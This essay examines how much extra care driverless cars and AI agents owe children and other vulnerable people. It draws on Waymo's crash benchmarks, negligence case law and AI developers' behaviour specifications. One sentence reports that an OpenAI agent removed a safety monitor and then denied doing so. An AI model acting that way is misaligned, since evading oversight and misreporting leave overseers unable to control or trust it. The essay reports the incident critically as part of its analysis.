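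That verdict on the second model may be a little harsh. The humans in the comparison had all come close to crashing, so braking earlier than they did isn't obviously a fault. But the study shows that two models with the same official description can behave very differently. Neither model deals with children or schools.

### How Waymo's comparison works

After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo said its car had braked as soon as the girl began to emerge and had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. Using its own model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

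Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes a model driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict) that is never distracted, sleepy or drunk, and acknowledges that no real person drives like this all the time. A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless one of them acts. A simulation places the model driver in the conflict and calculates when it would respond, then what its braking or swerving would achieve.

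A driver's response time starts at the first visible sign that others won't do what the driver expected. Drivers respond faster to sudden surprises than to gradual ones. Waymo's researchers fitted the model to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes involving attentive drivers, and found a response time of 0.63 seconds, plus 0.47 seconds for each second it took for the evidence against the driver's expectation to build up. A child who darts out gives nearly all that evidence at once, so the response time would be close to 0.63 seconds.

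Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for the model driver, then keeps whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to pick one. Waymo also gives the model driver a quicker response time in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles, which makes the comparison harder for Waymo's car to pass.

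NIEON is a fairly strict test of reactions. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used it on 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 10 collisions and 84% for NIEON's model driver.

But the model covers only what happens after the conflict begins. In the summary on Waymo's own site, Scanlon and colleagues state that it "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under evaluation, so the simulated human was going as fast as the Waymo when the child appeared. The researchers chose this design to separate how well a driver responds to a conflict from how well a driver avoids one, and it is a sensible way to study the response. But the 14 mph figure therefore compares two drivers who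 both reach the queue at 17 mph, and it offers no evidence about how fast an attentive person would have been going.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks this omission is the whole problem. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues for a comparison with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. He doubts that such a driver would have been taken by surprise, since drivers should expect a child to emerge from between vehicles at school drop-off. He thinks Waymo should have taken more care than usual, or kept its cars away from schools altogether while it was in trouble over school buses.

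Axios' *Robot vs. human* also reports his point that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. If safe driving depended mostly on reaction speed, young drivers would have the better records.

Koopman wrote before the NTSB found that the vehicles were queuing rather than double-parked. This hardly weakens his argument, because children often get out of cars waiting outside a school.

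The objection can also be put in NIEON's own terms. The model measures response time from the moment something violates the driver's expectation, which is normally that others will behave as usual. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to slow down and may already be slowing too, so there is no surprise from which to start timing. Koopman's careful driver similarly half expects a child when passing a school queue and has already slowed down.

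His argument has a gap, though, because he doesn't give the speed that a careful driver would have chosen. He also concedes that nobody outside Waymo knows whether the car had already adjusted to the scene. He assumes that it hadn't because Waymo would have mentioned it, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would help.

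Waymo's best answer is that its cars do avoid conflicts and that NIEON was never meant to measure this. In an earlier simulation of fatal crashes, Waymo found that its system prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn across its path. Waymo can also point to its record on real roads, which reflects both early caution and quick reactions. Over about 171 million driverless miles to the end of 2025, it reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

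That large difference makes it hard to believe that the cars are generally careless around pedestrians. It is less useful for judging this crash, because the comparison is with average drivers rather than careful and competent ones, and because a car could do very well across whole cities while still approaching school queues too fast. Figures for children near schools at drop-off time would be much more informative.

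### How much slower would have been enough

By Waymo's own numbers, its car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the girl. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount with each metre. Here it fell from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. By this rough calculation, a car that began braking at the same place, equally hard, would have stopped before reaching her from any speed up to about 15.9 mph, the square root of 253.

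| Speed when braking begins | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19.3 mph |
| 20 mph | 12.1 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 15.9 mph or less | stops before reaching her |

On these assumptions, the car would have stopped before hitting her if it had been going about 1 mph slower. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare. The table also gives Waymo's defenders some support, because a car going the full 25 mph would have hit her at more than 19 mph.

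Allowing for reaction time can only raise the figure of 15.9 mph, because a slower car travels less far before its brakes take hold. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the figure becomes 16.3 mph. Brakes that take a moment to reach full force also raise it.

The same method shows that, if both braked at 8 metres per second squared, Waymo's model driver must have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the Waymo to arrive at 14 mph. A human that much slower to react would have had to approach at roughly 12 to 14 mph to stop in time, depending on how quickly the Waymo responded. So a driverless car with fast reactions can go a few miles per hour faster than a careful human and be just as safe. Since the British standard concerns the level of safety, a company could fairly argue that its cars need not copy a careful human's speed. It would still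 have to explain a crash that a careful human, driving more slowly, would have avoided.

All of this assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the car at either speed, which is probably wrong. A car takes about a fifth of a second longer to cover 40 feet at 15 mph than at 17, so if she had stepped out at the same moment, the slower car would have been nearly five feet further back, which strengthens the case for slowing. But a car that had driven differently for the whole block could have met her at a worse moment, and a faster one might have been past before she stepped out. The simulations in *OnCue* show this pattern in 29 situations with cyclists, where one planner avoided a collision when it had one second to respond but crashed when it had three, possibly because in the shorter version it got through before the cyclist arrived.

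Hindsight is a bigger problem, because nobody could have known that morning that 16 mph was slow enough and 17 was not. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needed a little over three metres to slow from 17 mph to 6. If the girl had come out one metre closer, the highest safe speed would have been about 13 mph, and if she had come out two metres closer, it would have been under 10. A driver has to choose one speed for all the places a child might appear, and no speed above a crawl is safe for all of them. The calculation shows that small reductions in speed can matter a great deal beside a queue like this one, but it can't establish that 17 mph was careless.

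### What the difference means for a child

The harm from a collision also rises steeply with speed. Brian Tefft's 2011 analysis of US crashes for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety put a pedestrian's average risk of severe injury at 10% for an impact at 16 mph, 25% at 23 mph and 50% at 31 mph. The risk of death reached 10% at 23 mph. A 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faced about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. The crashes took place in the 1990s, so the figures may not fit today's taller vehicles well.

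By those averages, impacts at 6 mph and at 14 mph both carry less than a 10% risk of severe injury, but a car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. Waymo therefore has good reason to say that its car's quick braking made a difference for the girl, even if a slower approach would have made a bigger one.

Averages are a poor guide to the risk a nine-year-old faces. The injury curves that Kusano and colleagues used in Waymo's testing did not account for a pedestrian's age, and a child is more likely to be hit by the lower part of a car's front. To compensate, they counted a simulated collision with a child as serious if the estimated chance of serious injury was at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult.

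Waymo already holds its cars to a stricter standard where children are involved, though no law required the number it chose. That standard applies to the outcome of a conflict but not to how fast the car approaches one.

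## How courts decide how much care is enough

Waymo chose its own stricter standard for children, and another company could choose a looser one. If that company's car injured a child, a court might have to decide whether the company had done enough. American and British courts mostly handle such cases under negligence law, which judges have used for well over a century to decide when people should have done more than a rule required.

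### The four steps of a claim

People who sue for negligence have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. A defendant breaches the duty by being less careful than a sensible person would have been in the same circumstances.

Drivers can rarely deny that they owed a duty. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that many state courts follow, judges should presume a general duty of care unless a case is exceptional. According to Smith (2023), Iowa adopted this approach in late 2009, and its judges no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Foreseeability still matters when a jury considers breach, because nobody can guard against a danger they could not have foreseen.

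Arguments about extra caution are mostly about breach. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence*, a standard jury instruction with notes for lawyers, quotes a court's explanation that judges decide whether there was a duty and juries decide whether the defendant breached it. This makes outcomes hard to predict, since two juries could disagree about whether 17 mph was too fast.

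Careless drivers are liable only for harm that their carelessness caused. Someone who was reading a text message when a child ran out isn't liable if an attentive driver would have hit the child just as hard. A negligence claim also requires damage, so courts judge an agent's caution only after somebody gets hurt. A driverless car could pass a hundred school queues much too fast, and its maker would owe nothing in negligence as long as the car hit nobody.

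### Why obeying the rule is not a complete defence

Someone who breaks a safety rule has usually breached their duty of care. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), people are negligent if, without an excuse, they violate a statute meant to prevent the type of accident they cause and protect the type of person they harm. A driver who passes a school bus with its red lights flashing and hits a student has almost certainly been negligent, even at low speed.

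Section 16 treats compliance with a statute only as evidence of reasonable care, so a jury can still find that the defendant should have taken further precautions. Lawyers usually trace this idea to an 1892 case about a railroad crossing (Geistfeld 2014, *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*). The railroad had taken the precautions that a safety statute required, but the US Supreme Court held that this was not a complete defence, reasoning that legislators could not decide in advance what ordinary care would require in every case. Supporters of extra care make nearly the same argument about the point where Santa Monica's 15 mph zone ended.

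Under Section 16, people also can't be negligent for omitting a precaution that would have required them to violate a statute. Section 15 excuses some violations, including those where obeying would have been more dangerous. So a driver who crosses a solid line to miss a child may well have a good excuse, though the law doesn't require drivers to cross it.

Courts use statutes to find people negligent but not to clear them. Geistfeld argues that this is consistent, because in both cases courts defer to what the rule-maker actually decided. Many safety rules address only some of the risks in a situation. If a council considered only ordinary traffic when it set a speed limit, a court can respect the limit and still require more care near a school queue.

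Geistfeld thinks a court should accept compliance as a complete defence if regulators considered the full range of risks and rejected a particular precaution as too costly. This is the legal version of the worry that a company driving well below the limit counts safety twice. His view gives people who favour rules a good reason to write down what they considered. If a council had studied drop-off queues and decided against a 10 mph limit, a driver who went faster than 10 mph would have a much better defence than if nobody had thought about the queues.

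### Weighing a precaution against a risk

The most famous attempt to define when a precaution is required comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a New York pier, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after it, had left the evening before.

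In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reviewed earlier cases about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He suggested that a barge owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who doesn't take a precaution is liable when

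B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so Geistfeld counts on the right-hand side only the harm that the precaution would prevent.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that danger increases in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The bargee had been away for 21 hours with no good excuse, while wartime traffic kept the harbour busy. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

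An example with invented prices shows how the formula can favour small precautions. Suppose a car slows from 17 mph to 12 for 100 metres beside a school queue, which adds about 5.5 seconds to the trip. If this delays four people who each value their time at $20 an hour, B is about 12 cents. If an injury to a child counts as a loss of $1 million, the car should slow down if this prevents at least one injury per roughly 8 million trips past a queue.

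Nobody knows the real probability of an accident (P) beside a school queue, and people will disagree about the size of the loss (L), so the formula is more useful for seeing what changes the answer than for calculating it. When children are nearby, P rises because they may run into the road, while the cost of the precaution (B) stays at 12 cents.

### Whether children raise the standard

American courts have had to decide whether drivers near children must meet a higher legal standard or whether the ordinary standard just requires more care around children. In *Audette v. Lindahl* (1950), a Minnesota Supreme Court case, a five-year-old boy was watching workers oil and sand a street beside a park when he ran into the road. A truck carrying seven tons of gravel hit him while going only 12 to 15 mph.

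The trial judge told the jury that the driver had to take reasonable care in all the circumstances, and the jury found for the driver. The Supreme Court agreed that this instruction was correct but found it incomplete and ordered a new trial. Drivers who know children are nearby, or should expect them, need vigilance "commensurate with the greater hazard" even to meet the standard of ordinary care. The court thought that a driver should have expected children to come and watch the machinery.

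The Wisconsin Civil Jury Instructions Committee has a standard instruction called *Driver's Duty When Children Are Present* (1992). Under an earlier wording, drivers had to be more vigilant if they knew, or should have known, that children were in their path or likely to enter it. In *Burant v. Ortloff* (1971), the Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted an explanation from one of its earlier cases that drivers near children are held to the ordinary standard of care but must make a "greater effort" to meet it. The court had used looser language in *Ruka v. Zierer* (1928), which referred to a "special degree of care" where children's safety was involved.

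The driver in the 1971 case saw two small boys crossing the road and slowed to about 20 mph. Once they were across, he sped up to between 23 and 25 mph. A three-year-old then ran out from in front of a parked car, and the driver saw him only from six or seven feet away. The jury found that the driver had not been negligent, and the court let the verdict stand. If the standard had risen close to automatic liability, the driver would have lost.

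North Carolina's instruction makes the same distinction. The UNC School of Government's *Children (Including Those on Bicycles) on Highways and Streets* (1989) holds drivers to the care of a "reasonably careful and prudent person". Jurors may then consider the child's age, whether the child was alone, whether the child darted out of a hiding place, and children's tendency to act on impulse. These factors look a lot like Florencia Luna's layers of vulnerability, and jurors have weighed them for decades without needing a precise definition of a vulnerable person.

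California's wording sounds stricter. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 412. Duty of Care Owed Children* (2025) tells jurors that adults must anticipate the ordinary behaviour of children and be more careful with them than with other adults. Its notes cite the California Court of Appeal's *Casas v. Maulhardt Buick, Inc* (1968), in which a car ran over a four-year-old crossing a residential street.

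The driver in that case was going 15 to 20 mph. He knew children played on that stretch of road and that one might run out, but he never saw Michael and thought he had hit a dog or a cat. The court wrote that he had a duty to use ordinary care under the circumstances to notice children who might be in the street, and that he had to take greater care for them than for adults. The two statements are consistent if "greater care" means more precautions rather than a different legal test.

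The same standard of care can therefore require different conduct around different people. In Hand's terms, a child can raise the probability of harm (P) by being unpredictable and its severity (L) by being fragile, so more burdensome precautions become worthwhile. The same reasoning should apply to a frail pedestrian or someone in obvious distress, without a separate rule for each.

However, drivers must take extra care for children only if they have some reason to expect them. In *Lisowski v. Milwaukee Automobile Mutual Insurance* (1962), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge should not have given the instruction about children when the driver had no actual notice that any were playing in the area. But knowing that children live nearby can be enough. In *Blahnik v. Dax*, another Wisconsin case from the 1960s, a driver approached a small settlement at 50 to 60 mph, within the posted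 limit. He had never seen the girl he hit beside the road, but he knew that she and other young children lived there. The court thought a jury could reasonably find his speed too high.

### How slow British courts expect drivers to go

British judges usually decide these cases without a jury and give detailed reasons, which sometimes include how fast the driver should have been going. One January evening in 2004, a school minibus stopped on a main road in north-east Scotland to let off 13-year-old twins. It was nearly dark, and the bus had its hazard lights on. One of the girls went behind the bus, paused, took a step or two and ran. A car coming the other way hit her at about 50 mph, where the limit was 60.

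By the time *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) reached the UK Supreme Court, nobody disputed that the driver had been negligent. He could see the bus from at least 200 metres away but did not slow down. He told the trial judge that the risk of a child running out was "not his fault". The judge found that 30 to 40 mph would have been reasonable, and that the driver should have been going no faster than 40 for at least the last 100 metres.

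The driver could not have stopped in time once the girl appeared. But driving 100 metres takes about 1.1 seconds longer at 40 mph than at 50, and by then she would have been out of his path. Slowing early can therefore prevent a collision even if the driver has no time to brake once someone appears.

British courts reduce an injured person's compensation by their share of the blame, and the courts disagreed about the girl's share. The trial judge put it at 90% and called her crossing an act of "reckless folly". The appeal judges rejected that description and reduced her share to 70%. They thought he had paid too little attention to her age, the difficulty of judging a car's speed in poor light and the danger that a fast car poses to a pedestrian. The Supreme Court reduced it again, to 50%, by three votes to two. If her injuries had been valued at £100,000, she would have received £10,000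 after the trial, £30,000 after the first appeal and £50,000 after the second.

Lord Hodge, dissenting, would have kept the 70%. He pointed out that the driver was well within the speed limit and had failed only to slow down by at least 10 mph and keep a proper lookout, but he still counted that as negligence.

A driver can also be going too fast at much lower speeds. *Paramasivan v Wicks*, a summary of a 2013 case by the law firm Pedestrian Law Scotland, describes a 13-year-old boy who ran into a suburban road from between two parked cars at dusk. The driver was going 25 mph and said he didn't notice the boy until the car hit him. The court found that the driver should have noticed a gathering of children and slowed to about 15 mph, but it put 75% of the blame on the boy.

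Slowing down isn't always enough. RTA Law's *AB v Main* summarises another case, in which a driver saw two boys at the side of the road before one of them, an eight-year-old, ran out while looking back at his friend. The judge held that drivers passing close to children at play must make sure the children know they are coming. The driver had only slowed down, so she was liable, but the boy's compensation was reduced by 20%.

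#### Two drivers who had done enough

Courts have also cleared drivers who hit children at low speed. In *Kite v Nolan*, as the solicitors at RTA Law describe it, a driver came upon an ice-cream van on a sunny day, with three parked cars opposite. He slowed almost to a standstill to let another car through, then sped up to about 15 mph. A five-year-old boy ran out from between the parked cars, and the driver hit him. The judge found that the driver could have avoided the boy only by going slower than 5 mph and that the driver had not been negligent. The boy lost his appeal.

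In *Gadsby v Hayes* (2024), a 12-year-old girl on her way home from school in Leicester stepped onto a pedestrian crossing while the lights were green for traffic. She had looked left but not right, and the car was about 1.25 seconds away. The speed limit was 30 mph. After hearing witnesses and reconstruction experts, the High Court found that the driver had approached at about 20 mph, slowed to between 15 and 20, and hit her at around 16 or 17.

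The girl's lawyers argued that the driver should have been going no faster than 10 mph as she neared the crossing. The judge held that she had to watch for children and slow to 20 mph or less, even with a green light, and that she had done so. Reasonable care did not require her to slow to 10 mph, or even 14, given the good visibility, the wide pavements, the traffic signals and the absence of any child on the crossing or running toward it.

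She also found that the girl would have escaped her injuries if the car had hit her at 10 mph or less, but she didn't think the law required the driver to slow down that much.

Both drivers who won in these cases had already adjusted to what they could see, unlike the drivers in *Jackson* and *Paramasivan*. The dividing line was not a particular speed. The driver in *Paramasivan* should have been going about 15 mph, and the driver in *Kite* won at about 15 mph.

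### Real risks and mere possibilities

Children can run into the road almost anywhere, so English judges distinguish a real risk from a "mere possibility". A driver must take reasonable precautions against a real risk that a reasonably careful driver would have recognised, but the law doesn't demand extraordinary precautions against a mere possibility that would not have occurred to such a driver.

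The judge in *Gadsby* also relied on earlier warnings about hindsight. A court must compare the defendant with a reasonable driver, not an "ideal driver". In one of the earlier cases, an appeal judge warned that working out fine points at leisure in a courtroom can turn a duty of reasonable care into something like a guarantee of safety.

One of the girl's experts suggested that a reasonable driver at that crossing would have been ready to react in about 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, perhaps by hovering a foot over the brake. The judge rejected this standard as "a counsel of perfection". Waymo's model driver reacts to sudden surprises about that quickly, so on reaction time, at least, the company's benchmark is stricter than the standard an English court applied to a human driver.

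The judges have also warned against turning experts' figures on reaction times and stopping distances into a rigid formula for carelessness. A court would probably be wary of the calculation that the Waymo in Santa Monica would have stopped in time from 15.9 mph, and care more about how the street looked before the girl appeared, when a queue of cars at school drop-off was blocking the view. The blocked view makes the case more like *Jackson* than *Gadsby*, where visibility was good. But the Waymo was already 8 mph under the limit, so a jury could reasonably find for either side.

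The "mere possibility" test is hard to reconcile with the Hand formula, which can require a precaution that costs only a few cents even when the chance of an accident is tiny. The test is best understood as an allowance for human limits, since drivers who tried to think about every remote danger would miss the obvious ones. Software can keep track of many more possibilities at once, so it is not clear that an AI agent should get the same allowance.

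### The computer driver

California's instruction covers what "an adult" must do near children, but a driverless car has no adult at the wheel. Someone it injures can sue the manufacturer under product liability law, which deals with defective products. But such a lawsuit can turn an ordinary road accident into an expensive dispute about software design.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then claim that the computer driver drove negligently. The manufacturer would be responsible, but could still argue that the injured person was partly to blame. Widen is a law professor, and Koopman criticised Waymo after the Santa Monica crash. They want a statute because, in the US, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, and a computer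 driver could count as equipment or as a driver. Their category would keep it under state regulation.

Koopman's (2023) summary of the proposal, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, compares the computer driver with a reasonable driver, not an average one. A company could not defend careless driving near a school by showing that its fleet has fewer crashes than average, just as a human driver can't excuse one careless moment with twenty years of safe driving. The computer driver would also have to take more precautions near children, as human drivers do.

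Fleet averages can also hide a transfer of risk onto vulnerable populations. In their work on how safe is safe enough, Koopman and Widen list several tests that an automated vehicle should pass at the same time, including a limit on such transfers. A fleet could protect its passengers so well that total deaths fall, even though it hits more pedestrians than human drivers do. Negligence law would address some of this harm, because each injured pedestrian could bring a claim about what the car did on that occasion.

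The proposal would give courts a familiar way to judge extra caution without having to define vulnerability in advance. Its main weakness is that negligence cases are slow and depend on their facts. In *Gadsby*, the court ruled in 2024 on an accident from 2014. A developer that waited for rulings before deciding how fast to pass a school queue would be using guidance that was years out of date.

### If machines become safer than people

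A human standard may also turn out to be too low. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues for changing it in stages. American law tends to hold suppliers strictly liable when their machines injure people, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. People who cause the same injuries are liable only if they were negligent. Abbott thinks this discourages companies from replacing dangerous human drivers with safer machines. If a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, he would judge the machine's actions under negligence law too.

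Abbott would judge people against computers once computers are safer and practical to use instead. An attentive driver who hit a child could then be liable for reacting more slowly than software would have, despite doing everything a person could. Eventually he would also judge computers against other computers, so the standard would rise as they improved.

Abbott's approach may work better for judging how quickly a machine reacts than how cautious it is. Two cars can have equally fast brakes and sensors while one passes a school queue at 17 mph and the other at 12. A jury can't determine which speed was reasonable just from knowing that both cars are safer than human drivers.

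Existing law may already allow a higher standard for capable machines. According to LexPlug's *Dakter v. Cavallino*, a summary of a 2014 Wisconsin decision about a truck driver, everyone owes the same ordinary care, but jurors must take a person's superior knowledge and skill into account. A court could apply the same reasoning to a self-driving car that can see in every direction and never gets tired. This would hold the car to a higher standard without making human drivers liable for lacking those abilities.

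Under the Hand formula, better abilities could either increase or reduce the extra caution due. Constant vigilance is almost no burden for a computer, so a court could expect much more of it. But a car that reacts quickly also needs to slow down less, as the Santa Monica figures suggested.

### Agents that handle accounts and conversations

Much of this reasoning applies to software agents when the harm is physical. For example, the energy supplier's agent is allowed to disconnect households that have not paid. Cutting the power to a home ventilator could kill someone, so a court would probably treat the supplier's duty much like a driver's. The supplier could hardly deny knowing about the ventilator, because the note was in its own files. An employee could check first in a few minutes, which is a small burden compared with the possible loss.

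The supplier's own policy would be a poor defence. Geistfeld explains that courts defer to legislators and regulators partly because of their authority and expertise. Courts have much less reason to defer to a policy that a company wrote for itself, with its own costs in mind. The supplier would have a better defence if a regulator had considered medical equipment and approved the disconnection procedure.

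It is harder to decide what a software agent should have known than what a driver should have known. Drivers are responsible for children they ought to expect, but an agent may be able to read every record its company holds. Reading them all is a very small burden, which favours a broad duty under the Hand formula. But customers may not want a company to search their files for signs of frailty, and that intrusion is also a burden.

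#### Financial and emotional harm

Courts impose narrower duties when the only harm is financial. American and British courts generally don't make people pay for purely financial losses they carelessly cause, unless they had taken on some responsibility to the person who lost the money, as an accountant or adviser does. Even a bank's responsibility to its own customer has limits. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a woman whom fraudsters had persuaded to send £700,000 abroad argued that her bank should have stopped the payments. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank's duty was to carry out her clear instructions, not to question whether they were wise.

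That decision is a problem for anyone who wants a bank's agent to hold back a confused customer's payment. The customer might have no claim in negligence if the agent paid, while the bank could be breaking its contract if the agent waited without permission in the bank's terms or in regulations. British rules have since dealt with part of the problem by requiring payment firms, from October 2024, to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud when the money stays within the UK, with stronger protection for vulnerable customers.

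A company can still be responsible for financial harm caused by what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man booking flights after his grandmother's death that he could claim a bereavement discount later. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

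Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely emotional harm. They often require that the defendant put the person in physical danger or had a special relationship with them. Such a relationship can increase how much care the defendant owes. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 905. Duty of Common Carrier Toward Minor Passengers* (2024), a transport company that voluntarily accepts a child as a passenger must take whatever additional care is reasonably necessary for the child's safety. This rule might well apply to a robotaxi company that let children ride alone.

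A relationship with one person can even create a duty to protect another. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists who recognise, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. An AI agent could see similar warning signs in its conversations. But the duty in *Tarasoff* arose from a trained professional's work, and it is unclear how far courts would extend it to a company whose software talks with millions of people.

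Courts have begun to consider what chatbot companies owe their young users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking with the chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and other claims against the company to go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so the ruling didn't decide whether the company had been careless or what precautions it should have taken.

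## What AI software agents are told to do about vulnerable people

Companies that build AI models have to decide in advance how much care is due, whereas courts decide only after somebody gets hurt. Several of these companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. A software agent is usually one of these models with access to tools, such as an email account, a payment system or a customer database. The documents guide software agents roughly as the Highway Code guides drivers, except that each developer writes its own.

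These documents describe how models are intended to behave, and models don't always behave that way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its document. A week before releasing the latest version, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

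### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains why. As models take more consequential actions, they need to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The car that passed a school queue at 17 mph was in that kind of situation.

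Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and care as the last value. According to the article, a model acts with care when it pays attention to the situation of "those affected", respects the relevant social and professional norms, and produces dependable work. Harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. "Those affected" is a wider group than users, and it would include a household whose electricity an agent cuts off. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, already included preventing serious harm to "users or others" among the company's goals.

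The Spec covers third parties, but in very general terms. Someone's circumstances would naturally include being frail or nine years old, but the Spec leaves the model to decide how much more care that calls for.

OpenAI's "chain of command" determines which comes first when care for someone conflicts with an instruction. OpenAI (2025) set it out in the previous year's edition of its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts closely in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the chain fundamentally unchanged. Root rules come first, and only OpenAI can write them. Next are OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context can override them even without an explicit instruction. An energy supplier running an agent on OpenAI's model would be a developer.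 A household that the supplier wants to disconnect has no place in the chain, because the household doesn't give the agent instructions.

This matters more because the new edition of the Spec changes the status of its section on side effects, the things an action does besides completing the task. OpenAI wants its models to minimise irreversible actions, act in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises, while still finishing the job quickly and well. Mowshowitz points out that the section used to be a root rule and is now a user-level principle, which an explicit instruction can override. He regrets the change, but also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference because users could already override the section.

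That may be true for users, who are waiving their own protection. But if the supplier tells its agent to ignore side effects, it waives a protection that mostly benefits the households on its list, third parties who have no say in the decision. OpenAI did keep one related rule at root level, under which the model should treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it is explicitly told otherwise.

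#### Paternalism

OpenAI worries about models that follow instructions too literally and about models that second-guess them too readily. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment". For example, if a user may regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user think again, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers.

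OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in March. Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

The passage on the angry email works well for users, who can read the warning and make up their own minds. It is less helpful when the person at risk isn't in the conversation. A supplier may realize on reflection that it doesn't want to cut off a ventilator, but if it still does, the household needs some other protection. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also objects to OpenAI retiring a section headed "love humanity" as if it were a matter of style.

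#### Users under 18

OpenAI is much more specific about young users. Its Under-18 Principles add safeguards to the Spec's hard rules, which developers and users can't override. PulseAugur's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT model spec with new safety principles for teens* summarises the principles as prioritising teenagers' safety, encouraging real-world support, treating teenagers appropriately for their age, and being transparent. On higher-risk topics, the model should offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to seek help offline. Applying these principles depends on knowing or estimating the user's age.

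OpenAI has also worked on recognising users in distress. It says it has an expert council on wellbeing and a network of physicians who advise on how ChatGPT guides people toward professional care. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with an October 2025 update, and that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

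These measures protect people who are talking to the model. Suppose a father asks his agent to cancel the day's bookings, including the taxi due to collect his nine-year-old daughter from swimming. The user is an adult, so the Under-18 Principles don't apply. Only the general guidance about care and side effects protects her, and that is the part an instruction can override.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

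Anthropic calls its document a constitution. It emphasizes character more than OpenAI's Spec, which consists mostly of principles and rules of action. The version published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, but it mostly explains how Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to weigh competing considerations.

Claude's constitution covers third parties more explicitly than the public accounts of OpenAI's Spec do. Claude takes instructions from its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude (operators) and users, but Anthropic also wants it to care about the wellbeing of other people. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing their interests. Another passage compares Claude with a conscientious professional, who would not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf.

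Claude's constitution includes the safety of vulnerable groups in a long list of values for Claude to weigh, along with privacy, autonomy and access to information. Claude should also consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, and whether the people at risk have agreed to it. When a user wants help with something legal that endangers only the user, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally lean toward respecting the choice. Third parties haven't made that choice, so the constitution supports more extra caution on behalf of bystanders than on behalf of users.

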